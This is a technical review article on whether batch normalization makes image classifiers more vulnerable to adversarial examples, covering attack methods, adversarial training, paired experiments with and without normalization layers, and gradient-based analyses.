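# Batch normalization and adversarial robustness: the case against the layer, and its alternatives

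## Batch normalization, adversarial attacks and adversarial training

Batch normalization (BN) is a layer in neural networks, especially image classifiers, that uses the mean and spread of a batch of examples to rescale the numbers passing through it to a common range. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it at Google in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to make training faster, and it became a standard part of convolutional networks. Around the same time, researchers found that a slight, deliberate change to an image can make an accurate classifier give the wrong answer. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In 2019, one group argued that BN makes a network easier to fool, and another argued that it interferes with adversarial training, the main defence, in which a network learns from adversarial examples.

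### How the layer works

A network trains on small groups of images, called batches. Each convolutional layer turns an image into a stack of channels, where a channel holds the responses of one learned filter at every position in the image. BN treats each channel separately. Given the activations $x_1,\dots,x_m$ of one channel across the batch, it computes their mean and variance,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-\mu)^2,$$

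and then outputs

$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta .$$

The mean and variance are the batch statistics. The small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. (Ioffe and Szegedy write it as $\epsilon$, which has another meaning in work on robustness.) The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ along with its weights, one pair per channel. Without them, forcing every channel to have mean zero and variance one could limit what the network can represent. If $\gamma$ equals the standard deviation and $\beta$ equals the mean, the layer returns its input unchanged.

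If four images contribute one activation each to a channel, with values 1, 3, 3 and 9, the mean is 4 and the deviations are −3, −1, −1 and 5. The squared deviations add up to 36, so the variance is 9 and the standard deviation is 3. Dividing the deviations by 3 gives −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. If training has set $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the layer outputs −1, 0, 0 and 3 (ignoring $c$, which is tiny).

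If the fourth image is replaced with one whose activation is 1, the mean falls to 2 and the standard deviation to 1, and the outputs become −1, 2, 2 and −1. The second and third images still have an activation of 3, but their output rises from 0 to 2. So during training, what the network computes for an image depends on the other images in the batch. The effect is smaller in practice, since one image among 32 moves the mean far less than one among four. Each image also supplies a grid of values per channel, so 32 images with 56-by-56 grids give 100,352 values to average.

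At test time this dependence would be a nuisance, because a prediction should not change with whatever images happen to arrive alongside. The layer therefore switches to running statistics, which are averages of the batch means and variances stored during training. Call them $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r^2$. Since they no longer change, the whole layer collapses into

$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+c}}\;x + \left(\beta-\frac{\gamma\,\mu_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+c}}\right),$$

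a multiplication by one constant and the addition of another. If the stored mean is 4 and the stored variance 9, the example becomes $y = 0.5x - 1.5$, and an activation of 3 gives 0 in any company. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, remark that, strictly speaking, no normalization takes place at test time at all. The constants come from the training data, and if the test images have different statistics the layer does not adjust to them.

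### Why networks use it, and what can replace it

BN spread because it made training much faster. Ioffe and Szegedy tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with a network named Inception. Without BN, the network needed 31.0 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding BN alone cut that to 13.3 million. Adding BN, raising the learning rate fivefold and making a few other changes cut it to 2.1 million, about a fourteenth of the original number. Without BN, the same increase in the learning rate made the network's parameters overflow.

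Part of the reason is that the scale of the weights feeding a BN layer doesn't affect its output (again ignoring $c$). If all the weights double, the mean and standard deviation double too, and the output stays the same. Gradients with respect to those weights shrink as the weights grow, which limits weight growth at high learning rates. Ioffe and Szegedy also offered a broader explanation, that BN keeps the distribution of each layer's inputs stable while earlier layers change, but later researchers have disputed it. BN also reduces overfitting, because each image is batched with different images each time it comes up in training, which adds a little random noise to its activations.

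Batch normalization's dependence on the batch makes it work poorly when batches are small, and this led people to look for substitutes well before anyone asked about robustness. With two images per processor, the batch statistics are poor estimates. Wu and He found that the ImageNet error of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, rose from 23.6% with 32 images per processor to 34.7% with two.

The substitutes use the same formula as BN, including the learned scale and shift, and change only which values share a mean and variance. Activations in an image network have four axes: the images in the batch (N), the channels (C), the height (H) and the width (W). BN averages over N, H and W. Layer normalization (LN), instance normalization (IN) and group normalization (GN) don't average over N, so no image affects another and the layer does the same thing in training and at test time.

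| Layer | Averages over | Separate statistics for each | ImageNet error of ResNet-50, 32 images per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN | N, H, W | channel | 23.6% |
| GN, 32 groups | H, W and the channels of one group | image and group | 24.1% |
| LN | C, H, W | image | 25.3% |
| IN | H, W | image and channel | 28.4% |

Wu and He proposed GN, which includes the other two substitutes as extreme cases. It is LN with a single group and IN with one channel per group. GN's error stayed at 24.1% even with two images per processor. The errors in the table are for clean images and don't measure robustness to attacks, but they show that swapping the layer can reduce ordinary accuracy, which any comparison of robustness between normalization layers has to take into account.

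### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An attacker starts from an image $x$ that the network classifies correctly and looks for another image $z$, within a distance epsilon ($\epsilon$) of $x$, that the network gets wrong. Most work measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_\infty$ norm. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an epsilon of 8 means that the attacker can change a pixel of value 100 to any value between 92 and 108, and can alter every pixel at once. Some papers scale pixels between 0 and 1, where the same limit is about 0.031. Other papers limit the overall length of the change, the $\ell_2$ norm, which permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay the same.

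Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a unit adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $a$. An attacker who raises each input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$, and lowers each input with a negative weight by $\epsilon$, increases the sum by $\epsilon a n$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, this increase grows with the number of inputs, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Their attack applies this idea to a whole network. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits with pixels between 0 and 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, this single step made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the test images.

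Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of a single large one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(t)}),y\big)\Big).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The attack usually begins at a random point within the limit. Each step recomputes the gradient and moves every pixel by $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ then brings any pixel beyond the limit back to it. With a step size of 2 and a limit of 8, a pixel originally at 100 and now at 107 would move to 109, and the projection would return it to 108.

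Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under one. A robust accuracy figure applies only to a particular attack at a particular epsilon. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at an epsilon of 8. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

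Running PGD for more steps does not fix all its weaknesses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures to the fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. When a network assigns nearly all its probability to one class, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD without a direction for its next step. They showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant changed none of its decisions but made PGD far more effective. Changing the normalization layer can therefore raise the measured accuracy under PGD without making the network any harder to fool, if the change happens to enlarge the output scores.

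Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and uses it to measure robustness. Many studies of BN report only PGD results, so their figures are best read as upper limits on robustness.

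### Training on adversarial examples

Standard training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on clean images. Adversarial training first attacks the current network and then lowers the loss on the images that result. Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as a problem with two levels,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

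where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ for the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Each update changes the network, so the next batch needs fresh adversarial examples, and this makes the method expensive.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. The same type of network reached 95.2% when trained only on clean images.

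One way to win back some of that loss is to keep clean images in the training set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, write the general form as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,L\big(f_\theta(x^{*}),y\big)\Big],$$

with $x^{*}$ for the adversarial version of $x$. Suppose the loss is 0.2 on a clean image and 1.8 on its adversarial version. At $\lambda = 0$ the training loss is 0.2, and this is standard training. At $\lambda = 1$ it is 1.8: the clean term has vanished, and what remains is the purely adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the loss is 1.0, an even mixture of the two. Training with both terms goes by the name of mixed adversarial training, or hybrid in some papers.

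Papers differ on whether the mixing weight multiplies the clean or the adversarial loss term. Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained on an even mixture as early as 2014, put it on the clean term, as do Xie and Yuille (2019) in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. A weight of 1 in their formula therefore means standard training. At 0.5, the value they all used, the two conventions give the same loss.

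### The two charges

The first argument against batch normalization (BN) concerns networks trained only on clean images. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained such networks with and without BN and found that those with BN lost more accuracy under attack. They suspect that the normalization itself is the cause. They argue that giving every channel the same mean and variance discards information about how far apart two inputs were, which a classifier needs to keep a safe margin between classes.

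The second charge, from Xie and Yuille, concerns adversarial training on batches that mix clean images with their adversarial versions. BN computes one mean and one variance for both groups. If the clean activations in a channel average 2 and the adversarial ones average 6, the shared mean is 4, which fits neither group. Xie and Yuille hold that clean and adversarial activations do differ in this way, and that the shared statistics weaken the robustness gained from adversarial training.

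Either charge could be true without the other. BN might make a network fragile after standard training through some property unrelated to mixtures, since there is no mixture at $\lambda = 0$. It might also be harmless in standard training but do damage when clean and adversarial images share its statistics. Dual BN, which gives clean and adversarial images separate BN branches, deals with the mixture but keeps the layer that Galloway and colleagues blame. Normalizer-free networks remove the layer and control the scale of their signals by standardizing the weights, so a gain in robustness from using them could support either charge.

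Neither criticism, as originally stated, applies to purely adversarial training ($\lambda = 1$). The network trains only on adversarial images, so there is no mixture of clean and adversarial images to distort the statistics. Only experiments at $\lambda = 1$ can settle whether BN helps or hurts in that case.

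## Standard training with and without batch normalization

The most direct way to test whether BN makes an ordinary classifier easier to fool is to train the same network on clean images with and without BN, then attack both versions. Galloway and colleagues did this mostly with VGG, a family of plain convolutional networks numbered by layer count. VGG's development did not depend on BN, so a VGG network without it is still a normal VGG network. Inception and ResNet are more closely tied to BN, so removing it may disrupt other design choices made with BN in mind, and that disruption could itself change robustness.

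### The paired comparisons

The attack was PGD with 20 steps, at an epsilon of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.01 on ImageNet. These epsilons apply to rescaled pixels. The paper's appendix gives a pixel range of −1 to 1 for SVHN, so 255 levels cover 2 units and an epsilon of 0.03 is 0.03 × 255 / 2, or 3.8 levels. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the range is −2 to 2, which gives 1.9 and 0.64 levels. The conversions are approximate because the ranges are round numbers. All three values are well below the usual 8 levels, and the ImageNet attack could not change a pixel by even one full level. An epsilon of 0.03 also allows twice as large a change on SVHN as on CIFAR-10, so accuracies on the two datasets are not comparable.

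Each cell in the table gives accuracy without BN, then with BN. The ImageNet rows give top-5 accuracy, where a prediction is correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network and data | Epsilon, 0 to 255 scale | Clean | Gaussian noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | 3.8 | 92.6 / 94.5 | 83.6 / 78.1 | 27.1 / 10 |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 87.9 / 88.7 | 79 / 73 | 52.9 / 35.7 |
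| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 94.6 / 95.9 | 69 / 58 | 20.3 / 14.9 |
| VGG11, ImageNet | 0.64 | 88.6 / 89.8 | 49.2 / 50.0 | 37.1 / 26.1 |
| VGG13, ImageNet | 0.64 | 89.3 / 90.4 | 52.6 / 52.1 | 29.2 / 20.6 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.64 | 90.4 / 91.5 | 60.7 / 65.4 | 32.8 / 22.0 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.64 | 90.9 / 91.8 | 64.9 / 68.8 | 34.2 / 24.5 |

In every pair, the network with BN is slightly more accurate on clean images but 5 to 17 percentage points less accurate under PGD. For VGG8, the gap is much larger than the variation between random seeds. The gap also appears on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes, where VGG8 is 15 points less accurate under PGD with BN than without it.

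The two VGG8 copies on CIFAR-10 were trained at the same learning rate, 0.01, for the same 150 epochs (passes through the training set). Since BN's main benefit is arguably that it allows a higher rate, Galloway and colleagues also ran a set with a rate of 0.1 for the BN networks and 0.01 for the others, training both for up to 350 epochs. VGG8's accuracy under PGD was then 55.6% without BN and 40.6% with it. The gap appears at both BN learning rates, so it can't be due to holding BN to a low rate or to giving it a higher one.

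Deeper networks are harder to compare because they are difficult to train without BN. With standard initialization, VGG13 was the deepest network that could be trained on CIFAR-10 without BN, and even then one of ten random seeds failed. On SVHN, the first attempt to train anything deeper than VGG8 without BN failed. The paper's VGG16 and VGG19 results on CIFAR-10 (28.9% and 30.0% under PGD, both with BN) therefore have no counterparts without BN, and the matched comparisons on the small datasets come from fairly shallow networks.

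WideResNet, a wider variant of ResNet, was the exception. An initialization method named Fixup let the 28-layer network train with only one BN layer, just before the final classification layer. The comparison is therefore between many BN layers and one, and the two networks also differ in initialization. If a single BN layer is enough to cause much of the damage, as the same paper reports for a small fully connected network, then the gap of 5.4 points understates the effect of BN. Both WideResNets also scored far below both VGG8 networks under the same attack, so architecture mattered more here than BN did.

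The ImageNet results show the same pattern. Galloway and colleagues tested one pretrained copy of each model, taken from a public library that supplies no training details. DenseNet121, which uses BN, kept 34.8% top-5 accuracy under PGD, more than VGG13, VGG16 and VGG19 without BN. ResNet18, also with BN, kept 31.1% and beat the BN-free VGG13. Neither matched the BN-free VGG11. BN lowers the robustness of each VGG model, but its presence is a poor guide to how a network ranks against a different architecture.

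### Noise and common corruptions

Results are less consistent for random noise than for PGD. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, noise hurt the networks with BN more than those without it. On ImageNet, BN helped VGG16 and VGG19 by about four to five points and made little difference to VGG11 and VGG13.

Galloway and colleagues also used CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, weather effects and compression, at five levels of severity. Averaged over all 19, BN raised the error by only 1.6 to 2.0 points. Most of the increase came from the four kinds of noise. Under Gaussian noise, VGG13 averaged 64.5% accuracy without BN and 43.6% with it. For VGG8, most of the corruptions outside the noise group showed no difference beyond random error. For WideResNet, BN raised accuracy by 4.9 points on low-contrast images and by 2.8 on snow. Galloway and colleagues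 suggest that BN makes networks rely more on surface texture, which noise destroys and lowered contrast mostly preserves, but they didn't test this directly.

### How far to trust the attack

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, so the size of these gaps depends on how well the attack worked. Doubling the steps to 40 lowered the accuracy of VGG16 with BN by only 0.4 points, which is reassuring. The results of a second version of the attack are less reassuring. This version limited the overall length of the change to epsilon times the square root of the number of pixel values. Any change within the per-pixel limit is also within this length, so a thorough attack under the length limit must lower accuracy at least as much. On VGG8 with CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy less, leaving 65.6% without BN and 59.7% with it, against 52.9% and 35.7% under the per-pixel limit. The length-limited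 attack therefore missed adversarial examples that the per-pixel version found. Galloway and colleagues say that they did not intend a formal security evaluation, and they published before AutoAttack existed.

They checked for gradient masking, in which a network's gradients lead an attack in useless directions and make the network look robust when it isn't. To do this, they tested whether adversarial examples made on one network transfer to another. They made the examples from 2,048 ImageNet images on VGG11, once with BN and once without, and tested them on VGG networks of four depths. If the BN-free networks owed their PGD scores to useless gradients, examples made from those gradients should transfer badly. Instead, examples from the BN-free VGG11 transferred well, cutting the top-1 accuracy of VGG13 with BN to 42.9%, while examples from VGG11 with BN left the BN-free VGG13 at 58.2%.

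Gradient masking is therefore an unlikely explanation. The authors also take the result as support for the claim that BN networks are weaker, but their numbers are less convincing here because the comparison changes the source and the target at once. VGG13 does better with BN (42.9% accuracy) than without it (37.8%) when the source is VGG11 without BN, but worse (45.0% against 58.2%) when the source is VGG11 with BN. The BN-free source made the more damaging examples for VGG13, VGG16 and VGG19, whether or not those targets had BN.

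### Normalization without the batch

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the paired comparison on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and added ResNets with all BN layers removed. At an epsilon of 1, the PGD accuracy of ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 was 49.3% without BN and 36.4% with it. For VGG16, it was 63.2% without BN and 56.1% with it. The gap was almost the same when Benz and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss in the attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares output scores directly and so avoids the vanishing gradients that can stall ordinary PGD. Their ImageNet results add less, because the VGG models come from the same public library that Galloway and colleagues used, and because every ImageNet network scored below 2.2% at an epsilon of 1, with or without BN, which leaves little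 room for a difference.

Their more important addition was to try layer, group and instance normalization (LN, GN and IN). The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, with the perturbation limited to an L2 norm of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by about 1.2 on the 0–255 scale.

| Network and data | None | BN | LN | GN | IN |
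|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, SVHN | 95.4 / 63.9 | 96.3 / 51.2 | 96.3 / 56.8 | 96.3 / 56.4 | 95.9 / 45.8 |
| VGG16, SVHN | 95.8 / 62.2 | 96.4 / 52.9 | 96.2 / 59.6 | 96.2 / 59.5 | 96.6 / 47.4 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 90.1 / 51.3 | 92.5 / 39.3 | 90.5 / 42.4 | 90.7 / 39.4 | 88.4 / 31.4 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 / 34.0 | 93.7 / 28.6 | 92.5 / 28.9 | 92.8 / 26.7 | 90.7 / 13.4 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 / 29.2 | 95.6 / 9.2 | 90.4 / 7.2 | 92.6 / 6.4 | 93.4 / 10.8 |
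| ResNet18, ImageNet | 66.5 / 30.4 | 70.5 / 16.8 | 68.4 / 19.7 | 69.0 / 19.8 | 63.1 / 14.3 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 71.6 / 28.0 | 76.5 / 19.5 | 71.1 / 17.4 | 74.7 / 20.3 | 68.0 / 13.7 |

The network without normalization is the most robust in all seven rows, and the one with IN is the least robust in six. Benz and colleagues suspect that IN does poorly because it removes information about style, such as colour, which an attacker could alter only with large changes to the pixels.

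LN, GN and IN also make networks more fragile, even though they process each image independently and store no running statistics. Two proposed explanations therefore can't account for their fragility. Galloway and colleagues partly blamed the fact that swapping one image in a batch changes the outputs for all the others. In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) blamed stored statistics that no longer fit once an attack has shifted the activations. Either mechanism may still add to BN's vulnerability, but the fragility that all four layers share must come from something they have in common, such as fixing the mean and variance of activations or making the network easier to train.

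### Robust and non-robust features

Benz and colleagues explain the loss by the kind of pattern that a normalized network learns to use. They borrow their definitions from Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that adversarial examples exist because images contain patterns that really do predict the class but are easy to alter. A feature, in this sense, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average,

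$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho>0,$$

and robust if it still agrees after the worst change the attacker can make,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

Suppose one feature averages 2 on dogs and −2 on cats, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5. The attacker can only lower the dog average to 1.5, which still indicates a dog, and the same holds in reverse for cats, so the feature is robust. Another feature, perhaps a faint texture in the fur, averages 0.4 on dogs and −0.4 on cats, and the attacker can shift it by 1. This feature helps on clean images, but an attack can lower its dog average to −0.6, which indicates a cat. A network that uses both features will be more accurate on clean images but easier to fool than one that uses only the robust feature.

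To test the claim that BN shifts a network toward non-robust features, Benz and colleagues trained ResNet18 on images whose only useful information was non-robust. Each image carried a small adversarial change toward a randomly chosen class and was labeled as that class, so the labels look wrong to a person. With BN, the network began to improve on chance after about 25 epochs, while without BN it stayed at chance, 10% accuracy.

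They then built a dataset in which the robust features of each image indicated one class and the non-robust features another. With BN, the network's predictions at first followed the robust features, agreeing with them about 80% of the time after a few epochs. This agreement then fell sharply, and the predictions came to follow the non-robust features more often. Without BN, the predictions followed the robust features throughout.

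These are the paper's best experiments on mechanism, but they are harder to interpret because BN also helps with training. A network that fails to learn from faint patterns at one learning rate might succeed at another or with better initialization, and the paper reports no search over these settings. The non-robust features also came from a ResNet50, which normally contains BN, so they may simply be easier for another BN network to learn.

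### Measuring how steady the gradient is

Robust accuracy mixes two things together, how much useful information a network has learned and how much of it survives an attack. Benz and colleagues wanted a number for the second alone, and proposed local input gradient similarity (LIGS). To compute it for one image, they:

1. take the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, $g(x)=\nabla_x L(f(x),y)$;
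2. add a little random noise $\nu$ to the image, by default Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.6 levels out of 255;
3. compute the gradient again at the noisy image;
4. take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

The average over many images is

$$\mathrm{LIGS}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{g(x)\cdot g(x+\nu)}{\|g(x)\|\;\|g(x+\nu)\|}\right].$$

For a two-pixel image whose gradient is (3, 4) before the noise and (4, 3) after it, the cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the second gradient were (4, −3), the similarity would be 0. A value near 1 means that the loss is nearly linear around the image, a property that earlier work had linked to robustness.

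LIGS fell during standard training, and it was much lower with BN than without it throughout. LN, GN and IN lowered it too. Network width and depth, weight decay, learning rate and optimizer made little difference by comparison. When Benz and colleagues rewarded high LIGS during training, robust accuracy rose by a large margin with little loss of clean accuracy, so LIGS is related to robustness.

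LIGS can't replace a measure of robustness, though. The gradient of a two-class linear classifier points along the same line everywhere, so its LIGS is 1 or very close to it, yet Goodfellow and colleagues used such weighted sums to explain why small changes fool networks. LIGS measures whether the gradient keeps its direction, not how steep the loss is or how close an image lies to the boundary between classes.

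An unsteady gradient also makes a network harder to attack in a single step, which reverses the comparison. A single step works best where the loss is nearly linear, whereas PGD takes several steps and can follow a curve. Benz and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, a one-step attack, on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 4. VGG16 kept 51.3% accuracy with BN and 23.3% without, and ResNet50 kept 38.1% with BN and 28.2% without. Researchers who used only this attack would conclude that BN protects networks.

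The reversal matters for current work on architecture. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) describe an automated search for networks that resist attacks after standard training, with BN as an optional part of each block. They score candidates with FGSM because stronger attacks would probably push all of the scores close to zero and leave nothing to rank. They acknowledge that this gives optimistic figures, but going by the results of Benz and colleagues, FGSM may also favour candidates with BN for the wrong reason. The alternative is to run a stronger attack at a very small epsilon, as the paired studies did.

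### Examples that fool other networks

If BN-free networks rely more on robust features, and different networks tend to share those features, then adversarial examples made on a BN-free network should fool other networks more often. An attacker who can't access the target network would then do better to make the examples on a BN-free substitute.

Benz and colleagues tested this with an iterated version of FGSM. On ImageNet, adversarial examples made on ResNet50 with BN fooled six networks 74.2% of the time on average, compared with 90.3% for examples made on ResNet50 without BN. The six networks include ResNet50 with BN, the source of the first set of examples, so the averages understate the difference on unfamiliar targets. Against Inception-V3, removing BN from the source raised the rate from 34.2% to 72.1%. On CIFAR-10, removing BN from a ResNet18 source raised the average from 71.4% to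 89.6%. With three other attack methods, the averages on both datasets were also higher when the source had no BN.

This agrees with the transfer check on the VGG networks, where the BN-free source was also the stronger one. It supports the feature-based explanation only indirectly, because BN-free networks also have steadier gradients. An attack that follows a steady gradient may produce perturbations that depend less on the details of one network, whatever features that network uses. Stopping the substitute's training early also improved transfer, which fits either explanation, since LIGS is higher early in training.

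### Is it BN, or higher clean accuracy?

In every pair described so far, BN raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. This could have a simpler explanation. More accurate classifiers may be more fragile in general because they use more of the weak patterns in the data, and BN may be just one way to make a classifier more accurate.

Galloway and colleagues' results show that networks without BN can also lose robustness as they gain clean accuracy. Going from VGG8 to VGG13 without BN raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 91.7% but cut accuracy under PGD from 55.6% to 40.3%, a drop as large as the one from adding BN to VGG8.

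The paper's figures also allow a rough comparison at equal clean accuracy, which the paper does not include. VGG8 with BN and VGG11 without it both classify about 90.5% of clean images correctly, but accuracy under PGD is 13 points lower for the network with BN (40.6% against 53.7%). Another pair shows the opposite. VGG11 with BN has 91.2% clean accuracy and 43.8% under PGD, while VGG13 without BN has 91.7% and 40.3%, so here the network without BN is slightly more accurate on clean images but slightly less robust. Depth differs within both pairs, so either one alone is weak evidence.

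The results for LN and IN are stronger evidence. In six cases in the second table, a network with one of these layers is both less accurate on clean images and less robust than the network without normalization, so higher clean accuracy can't explain the loss of robustness. VGG11 with IN on CIFAR-10 loses 1.6 points of clean accuracy and 20 points under attack, and ResNet50 with LN loses 1.8 and 22. For BN itself, Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet with BN and one with Fixup reached nearly the same clean accuracy, but the one with BN had the lower LIGS. In their tests of input size, Galloway and colleagues found that adding BN to a small network for handwritten digits barely changed its clean accuracy but lowered its accuracy under attack by 44 points.

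Clean accuracy probably explains part of the gaps, but normalization also reduces robustness on its own. BN speeds up training, and LIGS falls as training goes on, so after the same number of epochs a network with BN may just be further along in the same process. Ruling this out would require saving checkpoints of both networks throughout training and comparing those with the same training loss or clean accuracy. Neither paper reports robust accuracy for checkpoints matched in this way.

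*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) used such a control to study memorization rather than adversarial robustness. The experimenters gave some training images wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing them. Networks with BN fitted more of the wrong labels, even among saved copies with the same amount of training, the same test loss or the same usefulness on the main task. BN therefore changes what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. Testing whether the same holds for adversarial robustness would require repeating the experiment with PGD or AutoAttack in place of wrong labels.

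A result on guaranteed robustness also suggests that training speed matters. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) compares ordinary architectures with networks built so that no layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs. For such networks, one can prove that no change within the limit alters the prediction. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images classified correctly with such a proof. The differences in initialization and BN accounted for most of the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, and for more of it when training was short.

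### Replications since 2025

The closest recent repetition is in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, a mainly theoretical paper by Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026). They trained small convolutional networks with and without BN on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and added four kinds of random disturbance. One added independent noise to every pixel, one shifted whole rows by random amounts, one did the same to whole columns, and the last changed only the strength of patterns already in the image. All four had the same overall size before clipping to the valid pixel range.

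With little noise, the BN networks often stayed highly accurate. Past a moderate noise level, their accuracy fell sharply, while the networks without BN declined more gradually. The difference was clearest on MNIST, for pixel noise and row and column shifts. These results agree with the 2019 noise results on small images and also show that the harm appears only above a certain strength. But the disturbances were random, not adversarial, so the experiment doesn't repeat the PGD comparison.

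Soleymani and colleagues also cite a 2025 workshop paper by Zeise and Vlaar, *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, as recent evidence against BN. That paper studies adversarial training, so it does not bear directly on networks trained only on clean images. Much of the research on robust architectures also uses adversarial training, and Valentim and colleagues complain that this makes it hard to see what the architecture itself contributes. No one appears to have repeated the paired comparison using AutoAttack on networks matched for clean accuracy.

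## Mathematical analyses of sensitivity in normalized networks

The paired comparisons do not show how a BN layer could increase the effect of a small change to an image. A single layer of a trained network shows part of the answer.

### The gain of a trained layer

At test time, a BN layer multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. The added constant is the same for a clean image and an attacked one, so it cancels when we compare them. If an attack shifts an activation by $\Delta$, the layer's output shifts by

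$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+c}}\;\Delta .$$

The fraction is the channel's gain. With $\gamma = 1$, a channel whose stored standard deviation is 2 has a gain of about 0.5 and shrinks a shift of 0.05 to 0.025. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a gain of about 10 and turns the same shift into 0.5. If a channel never varied during training, only $c$ limits its gain, and when $c$ is 0.00001, a common setting, the limit is about 316 times $\gamma$.

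The concern with BN is that it gives high gains to channels that hardly vary on the training data. A high gain alone isn't harmful, since a network without BN could learn the same multiplication. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so suppose that two of them each have a standard deviation of 1 and that their correlation is 0.98. One filter computes half their sum, which has a standard deviation of almost 1, and another computes half their difference, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.05 can shift either filter's output by 0.05, by moving the pixels together or in opposite directions. After BN with $\gamma = 1$, the shift is still about 0.05 in the sum channel but 0.5 in the difference channel.

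Training can undo this by learning a small $\gamma$ for the difference channel or small weights in the next layer, but standard training will do so only if that lowers the loss on clean images. If the faint difference between the pixels helps separate the classes, the network will keep it as the kind of non-robust feature that Benz and colleagues describe.

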